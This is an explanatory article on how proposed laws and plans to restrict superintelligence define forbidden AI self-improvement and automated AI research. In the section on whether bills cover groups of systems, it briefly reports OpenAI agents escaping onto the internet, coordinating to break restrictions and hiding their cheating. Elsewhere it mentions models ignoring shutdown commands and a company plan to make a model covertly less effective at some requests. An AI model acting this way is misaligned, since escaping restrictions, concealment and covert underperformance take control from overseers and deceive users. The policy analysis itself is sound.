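# How proposals to restrict AI define forbidden AI research and self-improvement

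## How AI is used to build AI, and what a ban has to define

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual tasks could also design better machines. AI companies now hand parts of their own research to AI systems, and campaign groups, scientists and legislators have proposed to forbid or limit the practice. Their statements, draft treaties and bills differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

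Lermen explains the worry behind these proposals with a simple model. Let C be the research ability of an automated researcher, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to its present level: dC/dt = kC, with k a constant. The solution is exponential growth, C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ. Human research lacks this feedback because a better model does not make the researchers smarter. The equation leaves out bottlenecks that do not speed up, such as slow experiments, the supply of chips, and ideas that get harder to find. Lermen acknowledges that others expect these to prevent an explosion. Someone drafting a ban can leave that dispute unsettled but must specify which of the jobs that AI systems already do in a laboratory count as part of the feedback loop.

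### From research idea to finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that produces such models: ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation.

Improving a model starts with an idea, such as a new way to reward correct answers, and a decision about which ideas get chips and staff. People still do most of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents write (an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested their judgement for *When AI builds itself*, its account of AI's part in the company's work. Anthropic collected moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models to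 suggest the next step from the same starting point. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in nearly two thirds of cases. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about a fifth of the time.

The next part of building a model is writing the code that defines it, feeds it data and spreads the computation over thousands of chips. AI systems contribute heavily to this code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing gives a newer figure of over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one counts lines that reached production, whereas the prospectus never defines a "contribution", as Infobae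 noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic, which sells Claude as a programming tool, reported both figures itself, and neither shows who decided what the code should do. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the work, though an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes.

A model learns from data, first a large body of text and later worked examples and practice tasks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude increasingly generates and processes training data. This makes a ban harder to draft, because a model that writes practice examples for its successor shapes what the successor learns without changing any of its code.

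Before a company commits to an expensive training run, it tests its ideas in small experiments. Current AI systems do these experiments well when someone else sets the goal. In one Anthropic project, agents built on Claude worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

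In its best-known claim about this kind of work, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The claim is also self-reported, since OpenAI both wrote the definition and did the measuring. The term "intern" needs some qualification too, because OpenAI's data show that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

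A training run is a very large computation on a cluster of chips, and much of the work is keeping it running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. AI systems also adapt the software that runs on the chips. In an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention", a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. The video is advertising, though Brown's claim is about a specific task.

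The last stage is evaluation, in which the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Claude does part of this work too, including safety audits. AI systems also supply some of the evidence about their own contribution to AI development. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier in much the same way.

Outside checks are rare. The fullest is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent eleven weeks examining the company. It found that people remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.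 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, summed up one of METR's conclusions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The support for that conclusion is weakened by METR's disclosure that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. On Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

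### Four meanings of "self-improvement"

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Willison uses it for posts about "when AI systems help train their successors", which is ordinary practice in 2026. Anthropic uses it only for a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened. A law that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would therefore forbid either what Anthropic and OpenAI do every day or something that does not yet exist.

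Taken literally, self-improvement means that a system changes itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) distinguishes an AI that alters its own code, for example by retraining, from one that builds a separate, more capable AI. Salib argues that capable systems would have reason to avoid both, because a stronger system might turn on the one that made it. His argument is about what systems would do of their own accord, but companies direct the work at present, so the argument gives someone drafting a ban little reason to leave out either case.

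A system can also help build its successor, the model that will replace it. The standard example is Claude working on the next Claude. The help can range from correcting one script to doing nearly all the work.

AI systems can also improve other AI systems that are neither themselves nor their successors. A model might shrink a speech recogniser to fit on a phone, or write training code for a rival firm. Anthropic tried to restrict some of this in June 2026. Willison quotes its plan to make its Claude Fable 5 model covertly less effective at requests aimed at frontier model development, such as work on training pipelines or AI chip design. The company backed down after an outcry from researchers.

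People also use AI tools to do their own research faster. For example, a researcher can ask an agent why a job failed instead of asking a colleague. Fewer people now attend the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up for such questions, and one team has stopped holding them.

No sharp line separates a researcher using an AI tool from an AI system that builds its successor. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI assists while a person mostly directs the work. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. Most readers would call a 2 tool use but hesitate to say the same of a 4. Epoch AI describes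 its ratings as quite subjective, which is acceptable for tracking a trend but makes them hard to use for deciding who has broken the law.

### Capability, activity and outcome wording

A ban can apply to what a system is able to do, to what somebody does with it, or to a result in the world. These clauses are invented illustrations and come from no actual proposal:

- Capability wording: "No person may build an AI system able to design a more capable AI system."
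- Activity wording: "No person may use an AI system to train another AI system."
- Outcome wording: "A developer must stop training new models once its pace of AI progress has doubled."

The capability clause applies even if the system never designs anything. The activity clause covers how the system is used, regardless of what it could do. The campaign group ControlAI takes this approach in its plan *A Narrow Path*. The outcome clause applies only after a measured change. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this sort, a twofold acceleration.

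A rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct its drafters never meant to stop, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct they did mean to stop. A loophole is conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without falling under its wording. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of terms and definitions, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

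The capability clause would outlaw a general-purpose model that a hospital uses to summarise patient notes if, in other hands, the model could design a better one. Yet the clause would miss a group of weaker systems that can do this together but not alone, and arguably a system that does nine tenths of the design and leaves the rest to an engineer. Test results also depend on the time, tools and computing power that the tester allows, so a developer could avoid the ban by giving the model one afternoon and truthfully reporting that it failed. One criterion in *Concepts in advanced AI governance* is that people should be able to tell in advance, ideally before development, whether a model will fall under a definition, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

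The activity clause avoids the testing problem, but it would cover the same hospital for using one model to label X-rays that train another. It would also cover a safety team that used a model to filter dangerous chemistry out of training data. It would miss a system that retrains itself, since no other system is involved, and it would miss improvements that need no training, such as better tools around a finished model. The word "another" is about as easy to get around as "in orbit" was, because a developer could present each new model as an update of the old one. A company could also have an AI system write all the code, have an employee start the training run, and say that a person had trained the model.

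Under the outcome clause, a developer that doubled its pace by buying chips would have to stop even if it used no AI in its research, while a laboratory that had automated everything but was short of chips could continue. The result would also depend on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The same company could therefore be over or under the limit in the same months, and a developer free to choose its own analysis could pick one that kept it under. Anthropic has also warned investors that its measurements lag, Infobae reported in *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), so it might detect a sharp acceleration only after the fact.

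### Five questions for every draft

Whatever its wording, a ban has to answer five questions. If it leaves any of them unanswered, a court or the developer will have to decide.

1. **Which systems does the rule cover?** "AI system" on its own takes in spam filters, while a numerical cut-off ages quickly. US export controls in the 1990s defined a high-performance computer by its speed, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*.

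2. **Which acts does it forbid?** A draft can name a few, as Anthropic did with training pipelines and chip design, or try to cover all of AI R&D. Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks include much that nobody would want to ban, such as writing a memo on results. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss them.

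3. **How much improvement is too much?** A bug fix improves a system slightly. Harder to place is what Brown calls a compute multiplier, a discovery that might let the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The model comes out no more capable, but the company can put the chips it has saved into a stronger one.

4. **How much human involvement takes an act outside the ban?** If human direction is enough, most of the work described above is lawful. If the rule demands real understanding, reading time becomes the limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Lermen estimates that ten thousand automated researchers would write roughly ten thousand times more than a thousand full-time human researchers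 could read.

5. **Whom does the rule bind?** It could be every developer, only the largest, the states that host them, or the individual researcher. Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison quotes, suggested that a slowdown need bind only the laboratory with the top-ranked model: it would give up using that model for frontier research while everyone else kept access, and the frontier would stop moving. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, and was pointing out that Anthropic's restrictions ran the other way, against outsiders. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would merely change who leads, and that a meaningful one needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have done so.

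## Banning systems by what they can do: the superintelligence bills

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to outlaw superintelligence, usually defined as AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Both bills define the forbidden system by what it can do. Because a ban that applied only once such a system existed would come too late, the sponsors added rules for work that might lead to one. Those rules, more than the definitions, determine how the bills would affect AI systems that improve AI.

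### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The full text was not yet public at the announcement, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so readers had to rely on a one-page summary. That summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a definition with two parts, either of which would be enough for a system to qualify.

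The performance part of the definition covers any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The disempowerment part covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Without the words about easy modification, a developer could train a system past the limit, switch off some of its abilities, and argue that the product on sale did not qualify. The words also widen the ban, because how easy a change is depends on who makes it. A laboratory with many chips and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) can easily make changes that a customer cannot make at all.

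*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office on the same day, describes a wider ban that also covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Under the one-page summary, a new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability. If a model ignored a shutdown command during a test, its developer would have to repair it under the summary's version, but would have committed a crime under the press release's.

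By 23 September the sponsors had published the bill and narrowed the definition. Their release introducing it, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changes the earlier summary's "a broad range" to "most domains" and "match or exceed" to "exceeds", so a system that only equals people no longer qualifies. The part on disempowerment now includes the destruction of humanity and omits the word "undermining", which might have covered a tool for political disinformation. The release also omits the phrase about easy modification, but this may be only because it condenses the legal definition into one sentence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the bill text in much the same terms as the release, with "most domains or tasks".

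As the sponsors describe them, neither limb includes self-improvement. According to Stan, though, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to alter how it works as a warning sign. Casar says the bill goes further. He told reporters that it targets "recursive self-improvement", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported, and his statement in the release lists "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" among the things it would halt immediately.

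These descriptions are not fully consistent. A system that changes its own functions is different from one that builds a successor, and a warning sign is weaker than a prohibition. The bill's pause on advanced AI could bring an immediate halt, which would stop AI-led and human-led development alike. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" would also exclude AI that develops new AI alongside people, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their current work.

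The pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). Stan reports that it would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. The administration in office would therefore have considerable control over how long the pause lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing permissive rules.

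The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. Its tasks would include monitoring frontier systems throughout their life and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who attempted to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

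The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-majority Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump has said that his government will encourage superintelligence. His executive order of 29 September, described in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, tells federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and tells officials to propose a definition of the new term for Congress to enact. For the purposes of the order, the term covers everything US law already calls AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals that people have set. If Congress adopted that usage, one federal law could ban artificial superintelligence while another applied nearly the same term to spam filters. American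 drafters now have to define the term rather than rely on its ordinary meaning.

### The British bill

ControlAI, which had earlier written *A Narrow Path*, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the Security Bill on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an individual member rather than the government.

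The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the ControlAI campaign, defines superintelligence by its power over the state. An AI system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to human cognitive performance, so nobody applying it has to decide how many cognitive domains there are or which humans to compare the system with.

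The definition does not require general intelligence. A specialised hacking system that could cripple police communications nationwide might meet it, provided the software counts as an "AI system". For that, the draft requires only that it adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A system that outperformed every living chemist but had no evident means of defeating the authorities would probably not meet the definition.

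The draft also covers three kinds of precursor, which it regulates because they could lead to superintelligence. It treats them as follows.

| Precursor | Meaning | What the Home Secretary must list | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable and essential input to work that contributes to superintelligence | Computing power | Designated suppliers keep a register of customers and report their capacity |
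| Skill | An AI capability whose growth suggests that superintelligence is near | Cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take prescribed precautions against improving it; deliberately seeking a material improvement is a crime |
| Accelerant | A research objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

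AI that improves AI therefore counts as an accelerant. ControlAI defines "automated AI research and development" as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI R&D "to a substantial extent". Its examples cover almost every stage of building a model: choosing hypotheses and designing experiments, training and testing systems, generating data, designing rewards, running whole research workflows, and designing chips. A developer would not be exempt just because its model wrote training data for a successor but did not work on the successor's code.

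A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage of the work.

Claude's everyday coding at Anthropic would probably be lawful under this test if it took place in Britain and engineers set the direction before each stage. Anthropic's project on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones is a harder case, because the agents designed the experiments themselves. The project would seem to meet both conditions unless somebody had approved those designs beforehand, and ControlAI's draft has no exemption for safety research. The draft also rules out the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes" when the charge is intentionally developing or facilitating superintelligence.

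However, a company could pass the same test on paper, because the draft requires someone to approve the experiments but not to understand them. An employee who glances at each batch and signs it off has approved it under the draft's plain wording. ControlAI anticipated this problem in its rules on precursor skills, under which a system still has a capability "independently" if the human part in exercising it is "nominal or perfunctory". The rules on automated research do not qualify "approved" in this way, but a drafter could add the same phrase there without changing the structure.

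Another difficulty is that an accelerant is an objective, but the crime is engaging in activities that fall within its description. A company that sets out to build an automated researcher clearly pursues the objective. It is less clear whether a customer who buys a finished one and leaves it running does too. Company announcements would be useful evidence of a company's objective. OpenAI has publicly pursued an "automated research intern", though it defines the intern as working under human direction and would no doubt rely on that definition.

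#### Who may change the lists

ControlAI's draft puts the Home Secretary in charge. The minister *must* list computing power, the four skills and automated AI R&D, and *may* add to each category. A new skill or accelerant needs Parliament's approval. A new resource takes effect unless Parliament objects, which is the draft's default procedure. The draft gives the minister no express power to remove the compulsory entries, which protects them from a later government that wants them gone.

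Something becomes an accelerant only once regulations describe it. The draft sets no deadline for making those regulations, although it gives the minister six months to set up schemes for self-reporting and whistle-blowing. The Act would come into force three months after it passed, but a reluctant Home Secretary could delay the regulations, and the crime of automating AI research would not apply to anything until they were made. Opponents of the delay would have to go to court to end it.

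#### Offences, defences and reach

The draft would make it a crime to intentionally do things designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, or to do things in reckless disregard of the risk. Facilitation expressly includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill and work on an accelerant. Deploying or operating a superintelligent system would be a separate crime, as would intentional work on an accelerant. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. After a conviction for developing or running superintelligence, the court would also have to order the relevant models, data, code and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

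Somebody who researches automation but never comes close to superintelligence thus faces the same maximum sentence as somebody who builds it. ControlAI presumably treats them alike because it thinks automation is the most likely way to reach superintelligence quickly. The draft tells courts to weigh the offender's role and any steps taken to limit the risk, so a judge could still pass a light sentence, but prosecutors would have a great deal of leverage over junior engineers.

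Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in forbidden work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft does not exempt government bodies, but it effectively exempts companies abroad by excluding activities that take place wholly outside the United Kingdom. An American company could go on automating its research in California, but the draft would cover it if a substantial part of the steps took place in a London office. ControlAI would address the foreign gap by requiring the government to seek an international ban.

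Some of the drafting would need to be fixed before it could support a life sentence. ControlAI defines a "material" improvement in a skill as one that a relevant expert would consider meaningful, but that definition applies only to the section on precautions. The section that creates the main crime uses the same word without defining it. The test for material autonomy also refers to its own subsection when it evidently means the previous one. Judges can usually overlook a wrong cross-reference, but they have less freedom to supply a missing definition in a criminal case, because people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids.

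#### The version before Parliament and the government's reply

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a law firm's account of the bill as Sobel introduced it, quotes a definition that differs from the campaign's draft in one word, with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". It also describes controls on precursors, new crimes with large fines or imprisonment, and a duty to seek an international agreement, all of which the draft contains. The two versions therefore agree in outline, but the article does not reproduce the list of precursors or the test for material autonomy, so those details may have changed.

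Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", but the definition he introduced includes none of these traits. A system could be illegal without having any of them, and a system with all of them could be legal if it posed no serious danger to national security. Someone who knew only the speech would therefore misunderstand the bill. Leaving the traits out may still be sensible, since the definition covers the harm and the list of precursors covers how a system might get there.

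The government declined to support the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. This is consistent with the government's answer to a question in the House of Lords in November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence, that its possibility should be taken seriously, and that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that members often propose such bills to raise awareness, and that the bills have little chance of becoming law without government backing. Sobel presents the threat as a matter for Britain's G20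 chairmanship as well as for domestic law, and says that more than 125 parliamentarians belong to a coalition supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules.

### Definitions for testing and for emergencies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their most advanced systems for testing before deployment, but it would not ban superintelligence. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, reports that the department would also have to assess "the potential for controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence" and recommend measures, possibly including nationalisation. A developer that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the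 text on Congress.wiki.

Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the elements of the senators' definition. The system must also have a potential capacity to change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system must meet every element, so one that rewrites itself but performs at an ordinary level is not a superintelligence under the bill. Neither is one that builds better successors without changing itself. Leaving out such systems does less harm here than it would in a ban, because the definition guides an assessment and carries no criminal penalties. Officials looking for the *potential* to reach superintelligence could still examine a system's part in AI research.

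Hawley and Blumenthal apply their testing duty to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause. The pause would therefore block development of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even though Hawley and Blumenthal's bill wouldn't require that model to be tested. Hawley and Blumenthal at least let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of an advanced system, which takes effect if Congress approves it.

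In Britain, Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definition requires all three abilities, so a system that had escaped oversight and was attacking British hospitals would not qualify unless it could also upset international stability. However, the amendment's emergency powers may not depend on this definition. The definition again omits self-improvement, which is reasonable in a rule meant for emergencies that have already begun.

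The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States instead leaves officials to judge which systems are dangerous. Congress therefore does not have to define a dangerous system, but developers know less in advance about where the limit lies.

### What the definitions catch and miss

Sanders and Casar's wording of 3 September came close to banning products that were already on sale. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually considered the stage before superintelligence, as the ability to match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Their wording required less, since "a broad range" of tasks can be far fewer than most. The same article summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current general-purpose systems can solve advanced problems in mathematics and science and write code, but still make basic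 errors in projects with many steps. Such a system might already match an average adult across a broad range of tasks, but probably not the leading specialist in each field.

The change to "exceeds" and "most domains" reduces the problem but doesn't settle which human a system should be compared with. It also makes the result depend on how domains are divided. If a model beats people at mathematics, coding and translation but loses to them at law and negotiation, it is ahead in three of five domains and counts as superintelligent. If law is split into contract, criminal and tax law, the same model is ahead in only three of seven and no longer counts. A statute could avoid this by specifying the domains or tests, but developers would then know which tests their systems should fail to escape the ban, and the list would need constant revision. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence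 as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". That definition requires no counting, but it would exempt a system with a single weakness.

A system that is very good at AI research and poor at everything else falls outside all of these definitions. It does not exceed people in most domains, and it cannot by itself overthrow a government or defeat the police. Yet it matters most in the feedback loop that Lermen describes, because it could help build a system that does meet the definitions. The American bill's pause would cover it only if its own training, or that of the model it was helping to build, reached 10²⁵ operations.

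That threshold also weakens as methods improve. Today, the pause covers a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations. After a fourfold saving of the kind that Tom Brown of Anthropic describes, the same model needs 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, and its developer may proceed. AI systems might be good at finding such savings, so a fixed threshold weakens fastest in the situation that Casar says the bill is meant to prevent.

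It is also unclear whether the bill would cover groups of systems. Sanders's office supports the bill by citing a July 2026 incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. But both criteria in the summary refer to what an AI system can do. If each agent counts as a separate system, a thousand of them might together have a prohibited capability while each remains legal. A drafter can fix this by writing "system or combination of systems", though a court would then have to decide when separate programs are working together.

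### Proving a capability before the system exists

A prosecutor who relied on the performance limb would have to show that a system exceeds human performance in most domains. Before training, there is no system to test, only a plan, some code and a reservation for chips. After training, the prosecutor can run tests, but the developer has already built what the law was supposed to prevent. Sanders and Casar partly acknowledge this problem by having their department supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, but if the system really could disempower humanity, an order to destroy it might come too late.

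The disempowerment limb is even harder to prove, because nobody can directly test whether a system could defeat a government. Evaluators have to infer this from substitutes, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network. A good score does not establish the larger capability, and a model may score poorly only because the testers gave it too little time. Systems may also conceal what they do. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents in the July attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The British definition has the same weakness, since it requires showing that a system can cause serious damage by getting past the army or the police. In a criminal trial, this uncertainty favours the defendant.

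The drafters' main reply is to regulate things that officials can observe earlier, the simplest of which is computing power. A developer must decide roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, so an official can apply the American pause without predicting what the model will be able to do. The definition lacks this advantage, which is why the pause would probably do more than the ban in the bill's first years. But the pause would also stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

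ControlAI's draft also relies on the developer's state of mind. Someone who does things "designed to develop" superintelligence commits a crime whether or not the work succeeds. This rule is easiest to apply to companies that announce superintelligence as their goal, so it would give them a strong reason to stop announcing it. Developers who don't state that goal could still be charged with recklessness. A prosecutor would then have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have ignored that risk. The draft presumes that the risk was substantial if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill.

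That presumption greatly affects what the bill restricts. Testers can measure skill at cyberattack in today's systems, long before any system meets the definition of superintelligence, and a minister could issue an emergency direction when a skill approaches a dangerous level. But general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. A model that gets better at finding software faults for companies to fix also gets better at finding faults that attackers can exploit. ControlAI recognises this and requires developers to manage abilities that share techniques with a precursor skill. Applied strictly, that requirement would cover most work on programming ability, so the bill would restrain ordinary frontier development as well as superintelligence. Supporters of a general slowdown may welcome that, but it might surprise a legislator who voted for the bill because superintelligence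 sounded far away.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for testing before deployment, which avoids guessing what unbuilt systems can do. But testing at that stage may come too late for AI that improves AI, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. The bill's prohibition covers deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could argue that a model used only inside the company is not yet in commerce. A separate House bill on measuring automated AI research addresses this problem more directly.

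ControlAI's rule on automated research, the clause in the British draft that deals most directly with AI improving AI, restricts an activity, so enforcing it requires no test of what any model can do. Once the regulations were in place, a prosecutor could bring a case by showing that a company had set out to let AI systems direct a substantial part of AI R&D without a person's approval before each material stage. The evidence would be project plans, messages and approval logs. Most of the argument in court would be over how large a "material stage" can be. If a stage is a single experiment, an automated laboratory would need a person to approve every experiment, but if it is a six-month research programme, one approval could cover everything the AI systems did in that time.

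## Banning the use of AI to improve AI: ControlAI's A Narrow Path

In October 2024, nearly two years before the British bill, ControlAI proposed a more direct rule in *A Narrow Path*, its three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. The first phase consists of national laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Later phases would add international institutions and a research programme for powerful AI that people can control. The national laws are based on four safety conditions, one of which is "No AIs improving AIs". The others are that no AI can break out of its environment, that every system stays within predictable bounds, and that no AI reaches superhuman general intelligence.

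ControlAI intends the condition to prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion" by keeping the loop of AI improving AI slow enough for people to supervise and understand. The condition is also meant to stop a "motivated actor" from using AI to break through the plan's other limits. These include licences tied to computing power, which, like the American bill's threshold, weaken as training methods improve. One commenter on the plan's announcement thought this was its main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop people developing better algorithms. The ban on AIs improving AIs partly addresses this, though people could still invent better algorithms themselves.

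"No AIs improving AIs" describes an outcome, so ControlAI also needed a policy to achieve it. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, the futurist David Wood (2024) lists that policy as a ban on "the development and use of AIs that improve other AIs (at machine speed)". Wood supports the plan and calls its list of policies as good a starting point as any he has seen. Several words in his version would need refining before use in a statute.

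A ban on use alone would let a company build an automated researcher and keep it ready. Adding "development" would prevent this, but it has the same problem as capability wording, because any good coding model can improve other AIs, whatever its developer built it for. The word "other", like "another" in the invented activity clause, also seems to exclude self-training, which ControlAI gives as an example of what it wants to forbid. "Any AI system, including itself" would be safer wording.

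The phrase "at machine speed" could narrow the ban a great deal or hardly at all. A coding assistant writes a function in seconds, so in one sense all its work happens at machine speed. But the phrase could also refer to the whole loop, from finding an improvement to having a better model. Then a laboratory that had automated all its research could argue that it was exempt because each new model still took three months to train. A drafter who wants to keep the phrase has to specify which part of the process must happen at that speed.

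### Minor help and a major role

ControlAI's plan would forbid any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". For example, a developer could not have a language model train itself by optimising its own weights. The plan would still allow smaller contributions, such as an engineer using GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to correct typos or write "trivial functions".

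These examples are very far apart, and even the forbidden one is open to interpretation. Read narrowly, ControlAI's example covers only a model that chooses the changes to its own weights, which is unusual because in ordinary training a program that people wrote adjusts the weights. Read broadly, it also covers a model that writes practice questions, grades its own answers and trains on the results. Claude already generates training data at Anthropic, so the broad reading would come close to banning normal practice in 2026.

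Most AI research falls between these examples. A critic of the condition, who also commented on the plan's announcement, suggested a useful test case: a function that searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how far to move the weights at each step. The function starts many training runs with different settings and keeps the best. The critic would call it trivial, and it may well take only a dozen lines of code, but its only purpose is to produce a better model.

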